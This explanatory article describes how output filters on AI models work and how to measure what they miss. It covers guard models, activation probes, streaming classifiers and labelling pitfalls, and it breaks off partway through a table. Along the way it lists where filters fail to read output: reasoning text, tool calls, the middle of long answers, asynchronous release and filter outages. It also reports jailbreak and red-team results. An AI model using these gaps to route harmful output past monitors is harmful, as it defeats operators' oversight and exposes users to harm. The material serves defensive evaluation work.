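# Output filters outside the model: what they miss, how to measure it, and how far layered safeguards can be relied on

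## What an output filter is and where it sits

An output filter is software that inspects what an AI model has written and can block it, replace it or stop it partway. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The filter sits outside the model and has its own rules or weights, which its operator can change separately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that act while a model is in use, lists output filtering as a standard offering at AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the four large providers it covers. Vendors call it a guardrail, content filter, moderation or safety classifier, and some of these names also cover checks on the user's request.

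Most models also decline some requests themselves. Developers train this behaviour, called trained refusal, by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that follow written principles, and penalising the others. A trained refusal and a filter's block can look much the same to a user, but they fail for different reasons and operators fix them in different ways, so anyone testing a service needs to know which one stopped a given answer.

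### One request, from arrival to delivery

Suppose a customer types a question into a bank's chat assistant, which runs on a rented model. An input filter checks the question first. On Amazon's cloud platform, the service checks the text against all the policies the bank has configured at once to save time, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the text fails, the service discards the model's work and the customer gets a message that the bank wrote in advance. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the bank's software instead receives an error code and has to determine what to show the customer, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

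A question that passes goes to the model, which may give a trained refusal. The refusal is ordinary text, so it goes on to the next stage like any other output.

The output filter then reads the answer. Some filters read only the answer, while exchange classifiers read it together with the conversation. Streaming filters score the answer while the model is still writing it. In the simplest arrangement, the filter computes a harm score and blocks the answer when the score exceeds a threshold. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as its model of a service.

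The service can then handle the answer in several ways. If the answer passes, it reaches the customer unchanged. If it fails, the service may replace it with a stock message or mask only the offending part, such as a name or an email address. Hu and colleagues also study an option in which a second model rewrites the flagged answer and the filter checks the new version once; if that fails too, the service blocks it. For some of Anthropic's Claude models, a different Claude model can answer when a classifier declines a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response names the model that produced it, and a tester who overlooks that field may grade the wrong model. A filter can also report what it finds and let the text through. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" setting that does this, which is useful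 for trials but offers no protection.

The filter may also fail to run. On Azure, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and only an error message inside the response reveals this. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message. Another provider might withhold the answer instead, so a tester should find out what happens when the filter fails before counting anything as a miss.

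Providers also differ in who controls the filter. In Ansari's account, AWS sells a filtering layer that customers configure, while Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. Google lets customers choose among five blocking levels for each of four kinds of harm, but also runs some filters that they cannot change. OpenAI provides a free moderation service that developers call before or after the model writes, so it can check only what they send. Two products built on the same model can therefore have quite different protection, and a claim that "the model" blocks some kind of content is hard to assess without knowing the configuration.

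It can be hard to tell a filter's block from a model's trained refusal. On Azure, a blocked answer has its own marker in the response. On Anthropic's service, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) note in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both return "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Another field names the classifier's policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, but it can be empty, in which case the response alone may not show which safeguard acted.

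Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of such safeguards, that a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the filter allows it. If the model declines, the filter has nothing harmful to catch and is not tested. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt obtains a harmful answer, therefore measures the two layers together. A low rate may result from a good filter, or from a cautious model with a poor filter behind it.

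### Why providers add one

One advantage of a filter is that an operator can change it without retraining the model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier against the technique in roughly two weeks, but this classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic changed its biology filter to block fewer ordinary health questions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules defining forbidden biology content, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. The company had released the model with a very broad biology filter so that people could use it while this work went on.

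Because filters can be updated quickly, test results can go out of date. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters, so a filter tested in March may behave differently by June. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

An output filter can also catch harm that is absent from the request. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is innocent enough that an input filter has no reason to block it, so only a check on the answer can catch the problem. For this reason, Inan and colleagues treat classifying requests and classifying responses as separate tasks.

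### Kinds of filter, from word lists to judges

The simplest output filter blocks any text that contains a word or phrase on a list. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes filters that use exact matching to block profanity or the names of a company's competitors. Anyone can see why such a filter blocked a sentence. But because it matches words without analyzing their meaning, it also blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word and misses harmful ones that don't.

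Verbatim-match filters compare the output with a store of known material. Microsoft offers one for text such as song lyrics, articles and recipes, and another for public source code on GitHub. These filters are mostly meant to stop a model from reproducing other people's work, and they do not catch a dangerous answer that the model writes in new words.

Small classifiers are the first kind of filter that generalises. Developers train them on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and the classifiers then score new text. Azure's main filter is one of these. It sorts text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and gives each a severity from safe to high. Such models can be tiny by current standards. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters that returns all its labels for a text in a single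 pass.

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to do this labelling. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, by training a general model with seven billion parameters on three quarters of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses, keeping the rest for testing. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories it violates. The probability of that first word serves as the score. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can edit the categories in plain language without retraining the model, although it may apply unfamiliar categories less reliably than those it was trained on. Later guard models follow the same design with variations; Qwen3Guard, for example,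 adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. The drawback is the computation needed for a guard model of 7 to 27 billion parameters to generate its verdict word by word.

General-purpose models used as judges are at the far end of the range. Instead of training a special filter, the operator gives a capable model a written rubric and asks for a verdict. The judge may even be the model that wrote the answer, which Ansari counts as a form of output filtering. Researchers also use judges heavily to grade experiments. Hu and colleagues, for example, combine the votes of three judges built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to decide whether a text was harmful. In some studies, the filter being tested and the judge grading it are therefore closely related models, and they may make the same mistakes.

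Activation probes do not fit neatly into this sequence because they read a model's activations instead of its finished words. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes probes that check for signs of an unsafe answer before the harmful content appears. Like an output filter, a probe does not change the model's weights, and its operator can retrain or remove it separately. Probes can be very small. The ones that Hu and colleagues released for sorting flagged conversations by intent and topic take up about 54 kilobytes. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, so a customer who only receives text from a provider cannot attach one. A probe fitted to one model's activations generally will not fit another's.

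Researchers disagree on whether a probe that reads a model's activations counts as an output filter. Wang and colleagues allow a guardrail to assess the request, the response or the model's internal features. Ansari classes reading activations as monitoring the model's reasoning, separate from output filtering. The distinction matters less in engineering practice because developers combine the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) pairs probes with separate text classifiers, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses cascades, in which a probe runs first and a language model that needs more compute runs after it. It makes sense to treat a probe as a filter when asking what an operator can change, but as something different when asking what the probe can read.

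### Misses, false positives and the headline figure

Every filter lets some harmful answers through and blocks some harmless ones. The table shows how a hypothetical filter handles 10,000 answers, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful answers that get through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of harmful answers that the filter catches, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the filter blocks, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.

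Papers define the rate of wrongly blocked requests differently, and the definition can make a filter look better. Hu and colleagues count the conversations in which a harmless request was blocked and divide by all conversations, including harmful ones, because they want to measure what customers experience. In a test set where half the requests are harmful, this gives half the rate they would get by dividing by harmless conversations alone.

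Lowering the threshold moves answers from the middle column of the table to the left one in both rows, so misses fall and false positives rise. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and it made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch. Microsoft lets Azure customers set a threshold for each category and choose different settings for requests and answers. A miss rate therefore applies only to a filter at a particular threshold, and means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

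Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is the figure most likely to mislead. The filter in the table is right 9,881 times out of 10,000, an accuracy of 98.8%, but a filter that never blocked anything would score 99% because only 1% of the answers in this sample are harmful. Only 0.2% of all conversations ended with a harmful answer on the screen, a measure Hu and colleagues call Harmful Exposure. It fairly describes the whole service under that traffic, but it depends as much on how rarely the model writes something harmful as on the filter.

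Even the miss rate can hide a coverage gap, because it is an average. A coverage gap is a class of harmful output that the filter misses much more often than its overall miss rate suggests. Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful answers were in English and 10 were in another language, and the filter missed 12 of the English answers and 8 of the others. The overall miss rate is still 20%, but it is about 13% in English and 80% in the other language. Closing the gap completely would raise the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so someone tracking only accuracy would not notice the gap or its repair.

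Such gaps are expected, given how people build filters. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that moderation classifiers rely on fixed lists of harm categories and a limited set of labelled examples, so they cover subtle harms and less-represented languages poorly. A test set drawn from the same pool of examples will tend to have the same gaps.

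## Deciding what the filter reads and when it acts

Some harmful answers get past a filter because it never reads them, or reads them only after the user does. To fix this, the operator has to send the filter more of the model's output or hold text back until the filter has checked it, since better training examples won't help.

### Before, during or after display

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most chat services stream their answers, showing the tokens as they arrive. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the service shows nothing until it has checked the whole answer, the user waits ten seconds for a 500-token answer, plus the time the check takes. The filter judges the complete text, and harmful text reaches the user only if that judgement is wrong. But *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a streaming filter, points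 out that the service loses the speed that streaming is meant to provide. Waiting is less of a drawback for images, since half a picture is of little use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a safety model that examines each final image before the user sees it.

Checking during generation shortens the wait. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure by default releases text in chunks that have already passed the filter, so the user waits for one chunk at a time. Anthropic's classifiers can end an answer partway through. The sample response in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* contains a little text followed by the "refusal" marker, so the developer's software may already have displayed the start of an answer before the filter stopped it. The customer pays for the tokens written up to that point.

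Acting before the answer is finished allows two errors that a check on the finished answer cannot make. The filter may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or it may stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins to explain what a chemical synthesis requires. The answer could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure, and the filter has to decide before the rest is written.

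Azure customers can also choose an asynchronous filter, which lets text through immediately and checks it afterwards. This adds no delay, but everything the model writes before the check finishes is released. Microsoft recommends the default mode for applications that cannot remove text after releasing it, and for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Removal depends on the customer's own software, and it cannot undo a screenshot or a command that another program has already run. Removing text also shows the user that something triggered the filter. A tester who saves only the final transcript will record a withdrawn answer as a successful block, so the log needs to include everything that appeared on the screen.

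### One label, hundreds of decisions

A streaming filter has to make a decision at every token, but most training data has only one label for the whole exchange. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about a chemical's history, after which one gives instructions for making a weapon and the other stays with the history. If training applies each answer's label to all its tokens, the shared paragraph is labeled harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The prediction that best fits both labels is a 50% chance of harm, which is wrong because the paragraph is harmless.

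*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's paper of January 2026, keeps the whole-exchange labels and changes how an activation probe learns from them. At each token t, the probe computes a raw score zₜ from the model's activations. A score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean a higher probability. The conversion is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). During training, the researchers average each score with the 15 before it:

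sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

For example, suppose harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones +4. If one harmless token mistakenly scores +12, the raw probability at that token is almost 100%. If the other fifteen tokens in the 16-token window score −4, the average is −3, or a probability of about 5%, and the filter lets the answer continue. When harmful text begins, the average rises by half a point with each token until all 16 tokens in the window are harmful.

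The other change concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The probe's total loss for an exchange is a weighted sum over its tokens, starting at the sixteenth so that every average has a full window:

Loss = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(sₜ)), where wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ/τ)

Here y is the exchange's label, and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to that label. The setting τ controls how unequal the weights are. Anthropic used τ = 1, which gives most of the weight to the positions where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The table applies the formula to five positions from the toy example.

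| Harmful tokens in the last 16 | Smoothed score | Probability of harm | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 0.03% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 1.6% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 12 | +2 | 88% | 11.7% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 16 | +4 | 98% | 86.5% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

If all five positions counted equally, the loss for a harmful exchange would be 1.40. Nearly 90% of that would come from the top two rows, where the text is still mostly harmless and the probe is right to give it a low score. With the weights, the loss is only 0.05, so waiting until harm appears adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. If the label were "harmless", the same scores would give a loss of 3.73 instead of 1.40. This larger penalty is deliberate, because one false flag cuts off the rest of a good answer.

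In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with a running average that favours recent tokens, which means storing only one number. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained without either change. Each change lowered the success rate, and attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe that had both changes and read every layer of the model.

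That figure includes late stops as full successes. The researchers graded the whole answer for harm but counted the attack as defeated if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, and they note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. *NExT-Guard* (2026) also counts an answer as caught if a streaming filter triggers at any point. Under either rule, a filter that stops an answer one token before the end scores as well as one that stops it at the first harmful sentence.

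Smoothing also makes the filter slower to react. In the toy example, the average goes above zero only at the ninth harmful token, so a shorter harmful answer could finish first. This matters little for weapons instructions, which run long, but more for a general-purpose filter. Lenin and colleagues required any stopping rule for their English filter to be able to catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens, which ruled out window averages. Most test sets contain few answers this short, so a filter could miss them and still get a good overall score.

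In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) also train a classifier on whole-answer labels. It treats each answer as a bag of tokens and learns which tokens matter most to the answer's label. But it combines the tokens into one verdict, so it does not determine where to stop.

### Teaching a filter where harm begins

HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, is a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the user's request along with the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It flags the answer if that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. The model is trained on labels for individual tokens. In each harmful training answer, the tokens before the harmful content begins are labeled safe and the rest unsafe. Where an answer turns from safe to harmful, training gives extra weight to the 16 tokens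 on either side of the turn.

The first version learned to judge the request instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues had trained it on 478,532 answers, and about 98% of the harmful ones were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well on this data by judging the request alone. To test for this, the researchers built 332 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The filter flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which a filter that read the answers but judged them badly would sometimes do. This suggests that the filter was judging the request. On the harmful answers, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began.

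The researchers then generated 106,043 more answers aimed at the filter's mistakes. They paired each safe answer with a harmful one that responded to the same request in similar words and at similar length. Both answers came from the same generator, because the filter might otherwise learn to tell them apart by writing style. About half of the harmful answers opened with safe text, such as a caveat or even a refusal. An earlier experiment had shown that the harmful counterparts were necessary. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts, false positives halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the filter began to treat whole topics as safe.

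The released filter averages the weights of the original and of a copy trained on the new answers. On six English benchmarks containing 12,347 answers, the miss rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5% and the false-positive rate from 23.0% to 14.3%. But on WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial requests, the filter missed 30.1% of harmful answers, slightly more than before. The scores may also overstate the filter's accuracy, because some of the new training material was based on its errors on these same six benchmarks. The researchers screened out copies and near-copies of the test items, but the filter was still trained on the kinds of case it had got wrong in the tests.

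Averaging the weights had a drawback too. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged filter's recall on harm that begins partway through an answer was 47.6%, against 72.6% for the corrected copy alone. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged answers that really are harmful), was higher, at 81.0 against 76.3. An operator who mainly wants to stop answers that turn harmful might still do better with the corrected copy.

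Lenin and colleagues timed a filter on one Nvidia H100 chip checking 64 answers at once. Each step took 23.7 milliseconds, so the verdict on any one token takes about 24 milliseconds. They divided the step time by 64 and reported 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream, which measures the chip's throughput but is easy to misread as the delay. Users notice no slowdown as long as the main model takes at least 24 milliseconds to write its next token.

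### How late the stop comes

Qwen3Guard's streaming version, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also uses token labels, but its developers estimate them with a method described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They cut a harmful answer off after each token and have several models finish it. If at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial, a large language model judges whether the text before the cut is unsafe on its own, because models sometimes continue harmless text in harmful ways. The developers label the first token that passes both tests as the start of the harm. In use, the filter flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that a single odd score doesn't stop the answer.

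Zhao and colleagues also built a version that reads the complete answer, to measure how much streaming reduces accuracy. The streaming version scored about two F1 points lower on average. In a separate test, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 answers, and the filter's first flag fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time.

HaloGuard 2.0 scored 83.6 on its six benchmarks, against 81.0 for the best streaming Qwen3Guard model, which has five times as many parameters. Lenin and colleagues took the Qwen3Guard scores from the earlier report, and Qwen3Guard's developers had not built training data around errors on these benchmarks in the way HaloGuard's had. The 2.6-point lead is therefore weak evidence that HaloGuard is the better filter. Neither report compares how quickly the two filters react.

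In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) measured the reaction times of the smallest Qwen3Guard streaming model, a probe called SingProbe, and their own filter, ToRA, which reuses most of the guarded model's computation. They set each filter's threshold to flag at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of a set of safe answers.

| Filter | Harmful answers caught at 5% | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 5% and 1% | Added time per token |
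|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 and 17 tokens | 84–89% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 and 12 tokens | under 2% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 and 8.3 tokens | 3–4% |

At the stricter setting, Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 39% of the harmful answers and took longer to stop those it caught. The added time looks large because Zibakhsh and colleagues used the filter on a very small model, no bigger than the filter itself, running on a single user's machine. The same filter would add proportionally less time to a large model.

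An operator can use these delays to decide how much text to hold back. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer where no leak of the most severe content is acceptable. At 50 tokens a second, a seven-token buffer delays the text by about a seventh of a second. But if the filter's median delay is seven tokens, roughly half of the answers it catches will still leak some harmful text, so the buffer has to be long enough for the slower detections. Some filters save computing by checking less often, an option that *PGuard* (2026) offers for models that handle images and text. Scoring only every eight tokens can increase a filter's delay by as many as seven tokens.

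### Output that a text filter does not read

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services show this text to users. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained only on final answers, and its developers leave reasoning to a later release. Qwen3Guard covers reasoning, but with weaker results. In 569 samples that included reasoning, its streaming version detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to models' informal, loosely structured reasoning.

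Agents pose a different problem because much of their output is not addressed to the user. An agent might write a program, save it through a tool call and reply "Done", and a filter on the reply would read only that word. HaloGuard 2.0 excludes tool calls, actions and retrieved documents unless their text appears in the answer. The filter may therefore check a program that the agent prints in its answer but not the same program saved to a file.

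A filter can also miss text when an answer is too long for it to read in full. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, they score one stretch from the start and another from the end, which together cover roughly twice that length. If an answer is longer still, the middle is not scored, and a test made up of short answers would not reveal this.

On Azure, the filter covers text models and the DALL-E image models but not Whisper, the speech-to-text model, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*. The filter therefore doesn't check a Whisper transcript that an application displays directly, though it can check one that the application sends to a chat model as part of the prompt. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT's image generator describes checks on the written request, any pictures the user supplies and the finished image.

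Image safeguards failed in ordinary use in early 2026. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, examined more than 20,000 images made by the chatbot Grok and 50,000 user requests. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, published on January 5, reported that 53% of the images contained people in minimal clothing, which does not by itself make an image harmful. About 2% showed people whom Google's Gemini model classified as appearing to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics also found illegal Nazi and Islamic State material, and it blamed a lack of guardrails.

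A check on the finished image can also fail. In June, Malwarebytes reported that the security company Mindgard had obtained violent and sexual images from ChatGPT despite OpenAI's safeguards, including its check before display. One reason these checks fail is that image classifiers can miss explicit content when harmless parts of the scene change, as Xie, Xie and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*.

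OpenAI's September system card gives results for a later image model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, on prompts written to produce forbidden images. Overall, 1.09% of the prompts led to an unsafe image that would have passed the safeguards and reached the user. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts and let an unsafe image through on 0.52%, or about one for every 170 blocks. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and let an unsafe image through on 2.86%, or more than one for every four blocks. The blocks include requests that OpenAI's system refused before making an image, so these figures measure all the safeguards together.

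## Measuring how much a filter misses

To measure an output filter separately from a service's other safeguards, a tester needs a set of answers that really are harmful. The tester first writes the policy as categories that different people would apply in the same way, then collects harmful answers and harmless ones that closely resemble them, labels every answer, sets the filter's threshold on ordinary traffic, and reports the miss rate for each kind of answer with an uncertainty interval. A mistake in an early step can easily change the results by more than the difference between two good filters.

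### Writing the policy and collecting answers

A test should count a miss only when the filter's policy forbids the answer. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on harmful answers about finance, medicine and law, using 13 categories that include fraud and unqualified professional advice. Microsoft's Azure filter got an F1 score of 2.6 out of 100 and OpenAI's moderation service got 0.6, while the guard model WildGuard got 77.4. But Azure's main filter covers only four categories, which don't include fraud or professional advice. Its low score matters to a bank that wants to stop fraudulent advice, but is little evidence of how well the filter catches the harms it is meant to catch.

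Category names also need definitions. One of Choi and colleagues' harmful examples explains how to profit by betting on both sides of an event with different bookmakers. This is not always illegal, but many betting platforms forbid it. The written policy has to specify whether such cases count as harmful, preferably with examples of content that does and doesn't. Some categories need more detailed definitions than others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five benchmarks that all drew their categories from AI providers' usage policies. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

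If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, testers would have to label about 300,000 random answers from ordinary traffic to find 300 harmful ones. They can instead collect harmful answers by sending harmful requests to a model that complies easily. Choi and colleagues used an early Mistral model for this, and a newer Gemma model to write refusals. However, a filter trained on text from the same two models may learn to recognise their styles. Lenin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single generator.

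The harmless examples should cover the same topics as the harmful ones. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for requests in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They merged five benchmarks, removed prompts that overlapped in meaning, and paired each of the 417 remaining harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a question about how bomb technology has evolved, so a filter that reacts to the word "bomb" will flag both. For an output filter, the tester needs pairs of answers, such as the 332 that Lenin and colleagues built to test HaloGuard.

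Anyone who also trains or tunes a filter has to keep the test questions out of the training data. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, collected answers to the same questions from up to 16 models and put all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. If they had split the answers at random, a classifier could have memorised a question during training and then flagged another model's answer to it without judging the answer.

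### Labelling the answers

To test an output filter, the labels have to describe the answers. In Jeon and colleagues' final test set, each of the 42,899 answers instead has the label of the request that prompted it. A refusal of a harmful request is therefore labeled harmful, and correctly letting it through counts as a miss.

Paying people to read tens of thousands of answers is expensive, so many studies use a language model as the judge. The choice of judge and instructions can greatly change the result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the same answers through the scorers of all five benchmarks. For one set of prompts, one scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe and another about 12%. The second counted only answers with specific harmful details, while the first seems to have counted almost anything that looked like an answer.

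Using several judges helps less than one might hope. Jeon and colleagues had seven judges rate about 563,000 answers and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.23. To get cleaner training labels, the researchers discarded the contested answers, which made up 45% of the data, and kappa rose to about 0.8. Doing the same to a test set would remove the borderline answers, where a filter is most likely to fail.

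Judges can also agree and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 6,642 answers, most of them to adversarial requests. An automatic judge had rated all of these answers harmful, but by the paper's counts people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. When all but one of the judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. Because people labelled only answers that a judge had flagged, the sample left out most of the easy refusals, so these results do not mean that judges are near chance on everything. The sample also cannot show how often that judge overlooks harm.

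*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, reports a smaller check in which people labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The results can be used to calculate how label errors affect a miss rate.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

Suppose a perfect filter blocked exactly the 186 answers that people called unsafe. The judge was overcautious and labeled 226 answers harmful, including 43 that this filter would let through, so the filter's measured miss rate would be 19%. A judge that overlooks the same harmful answers as the filter would instead make the miss rate look too low.

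A tester can estimate an automatic judge's errors by having people label a random sample of its "unsafe" verdicts and another of its "safe" ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. If the judge marks 200 answers unsafe and its precision is 60%, about 120 are unsafe. Someone should also read every apparent miss, since a good filter produces few. The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts. Choi and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between their experts and a panel of three language models, but the experts were checking labels the models had already assigned, and only in finance.

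### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

The tester should set the threshold before counting misses, usually by deciding what share of harmless answers the service can tolerate blocking. For a target of 1% and a sample of 20,000 harmless answers from real use, the threshold goes just below the 200th-highest score. Someone should read the highest-scoring answers before the threshold is set, because a few may be harmful. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a method that uses only harmless samples, which are plentiful, and recalibrates at each release because retraining changes the scores.

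A research dataset of harmless prompts is a poor substitute for real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations, with thresholds intended to give 5% false positives on a curated set. On prompts from real users, the rate was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Calibrating one detector on the same number of real prompts lowered its false-positive rate, so sample size does not explain the problem.

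Filters with similar F1 scores can catch very different shares of harmful cases at a strict threshold. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared a small classifier with a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The classifier's average F1 score was 82.9 and the reasoning guard's was 82.05. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 44.8% of harmful cases and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of a similar guard's scores were at the extremes, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold.

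Xin and colleagues tested six filters on plain requests, without jailbreaks:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| O3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a judge | 99% | 14% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged everything, even at the researchers' threshold of 0.99. The paper's examples of wrongly flagged text are all requests, and GradSafe cannot process answers, so the table appears to describe input filtering. If so, its first column does not measure the recall of an output filter.

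The figures for Llama Guard show why the false-positive rate matters so much. If an output filter had the same error rates and one answer in 1,000 was harmful, then out of 100,000 answers it would flag 96 of the 100 harmful ones and 5,994 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 96 of its 6,090 flags, about 1.6%, would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, which is the rate Anthropic used to set the threshold for its probe.

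The 6% was measured on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower. A tester needs requests like these to check whether the filter distinguishes sensitive topics from actual harm, and ordinary harmless requests to estimate how many customers it will block.

A filter's flags are more often right when harmful content is more common. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a phishing detector that catches 99.6% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 0.8% of legitimate ones. If 2% of emails are phishing, about 71% of its flags are right, but if 0.1% were phishing, about 11% would be right.

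### What a detection rate divides by

For their main experiment, Xin and colleagues ran ten jailbreak methods against seven language models. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. The researchers report three rates for each filter:

- Input detection rate = requests flagged ÷ all harmful requests
- Output detection rate = answers flagged ÷ all harmful requests
- Pass rate = cases where the filter flagged neither the request nor the answer ÷ all harmful requests

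They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak method. The best pass rates were mostly under 5%. They concluded that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, may have overestimated how well these methods work in practice.

The output detection rate is hard to interpret because it divides by all harmful requests, including those the model refused. The problem is clearest for a method called DeepInception when used against the model Qwen2.5-7B:

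| Filter | Attack success without a filter | Output detection rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama Guard | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| O3 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 73% | 18% |

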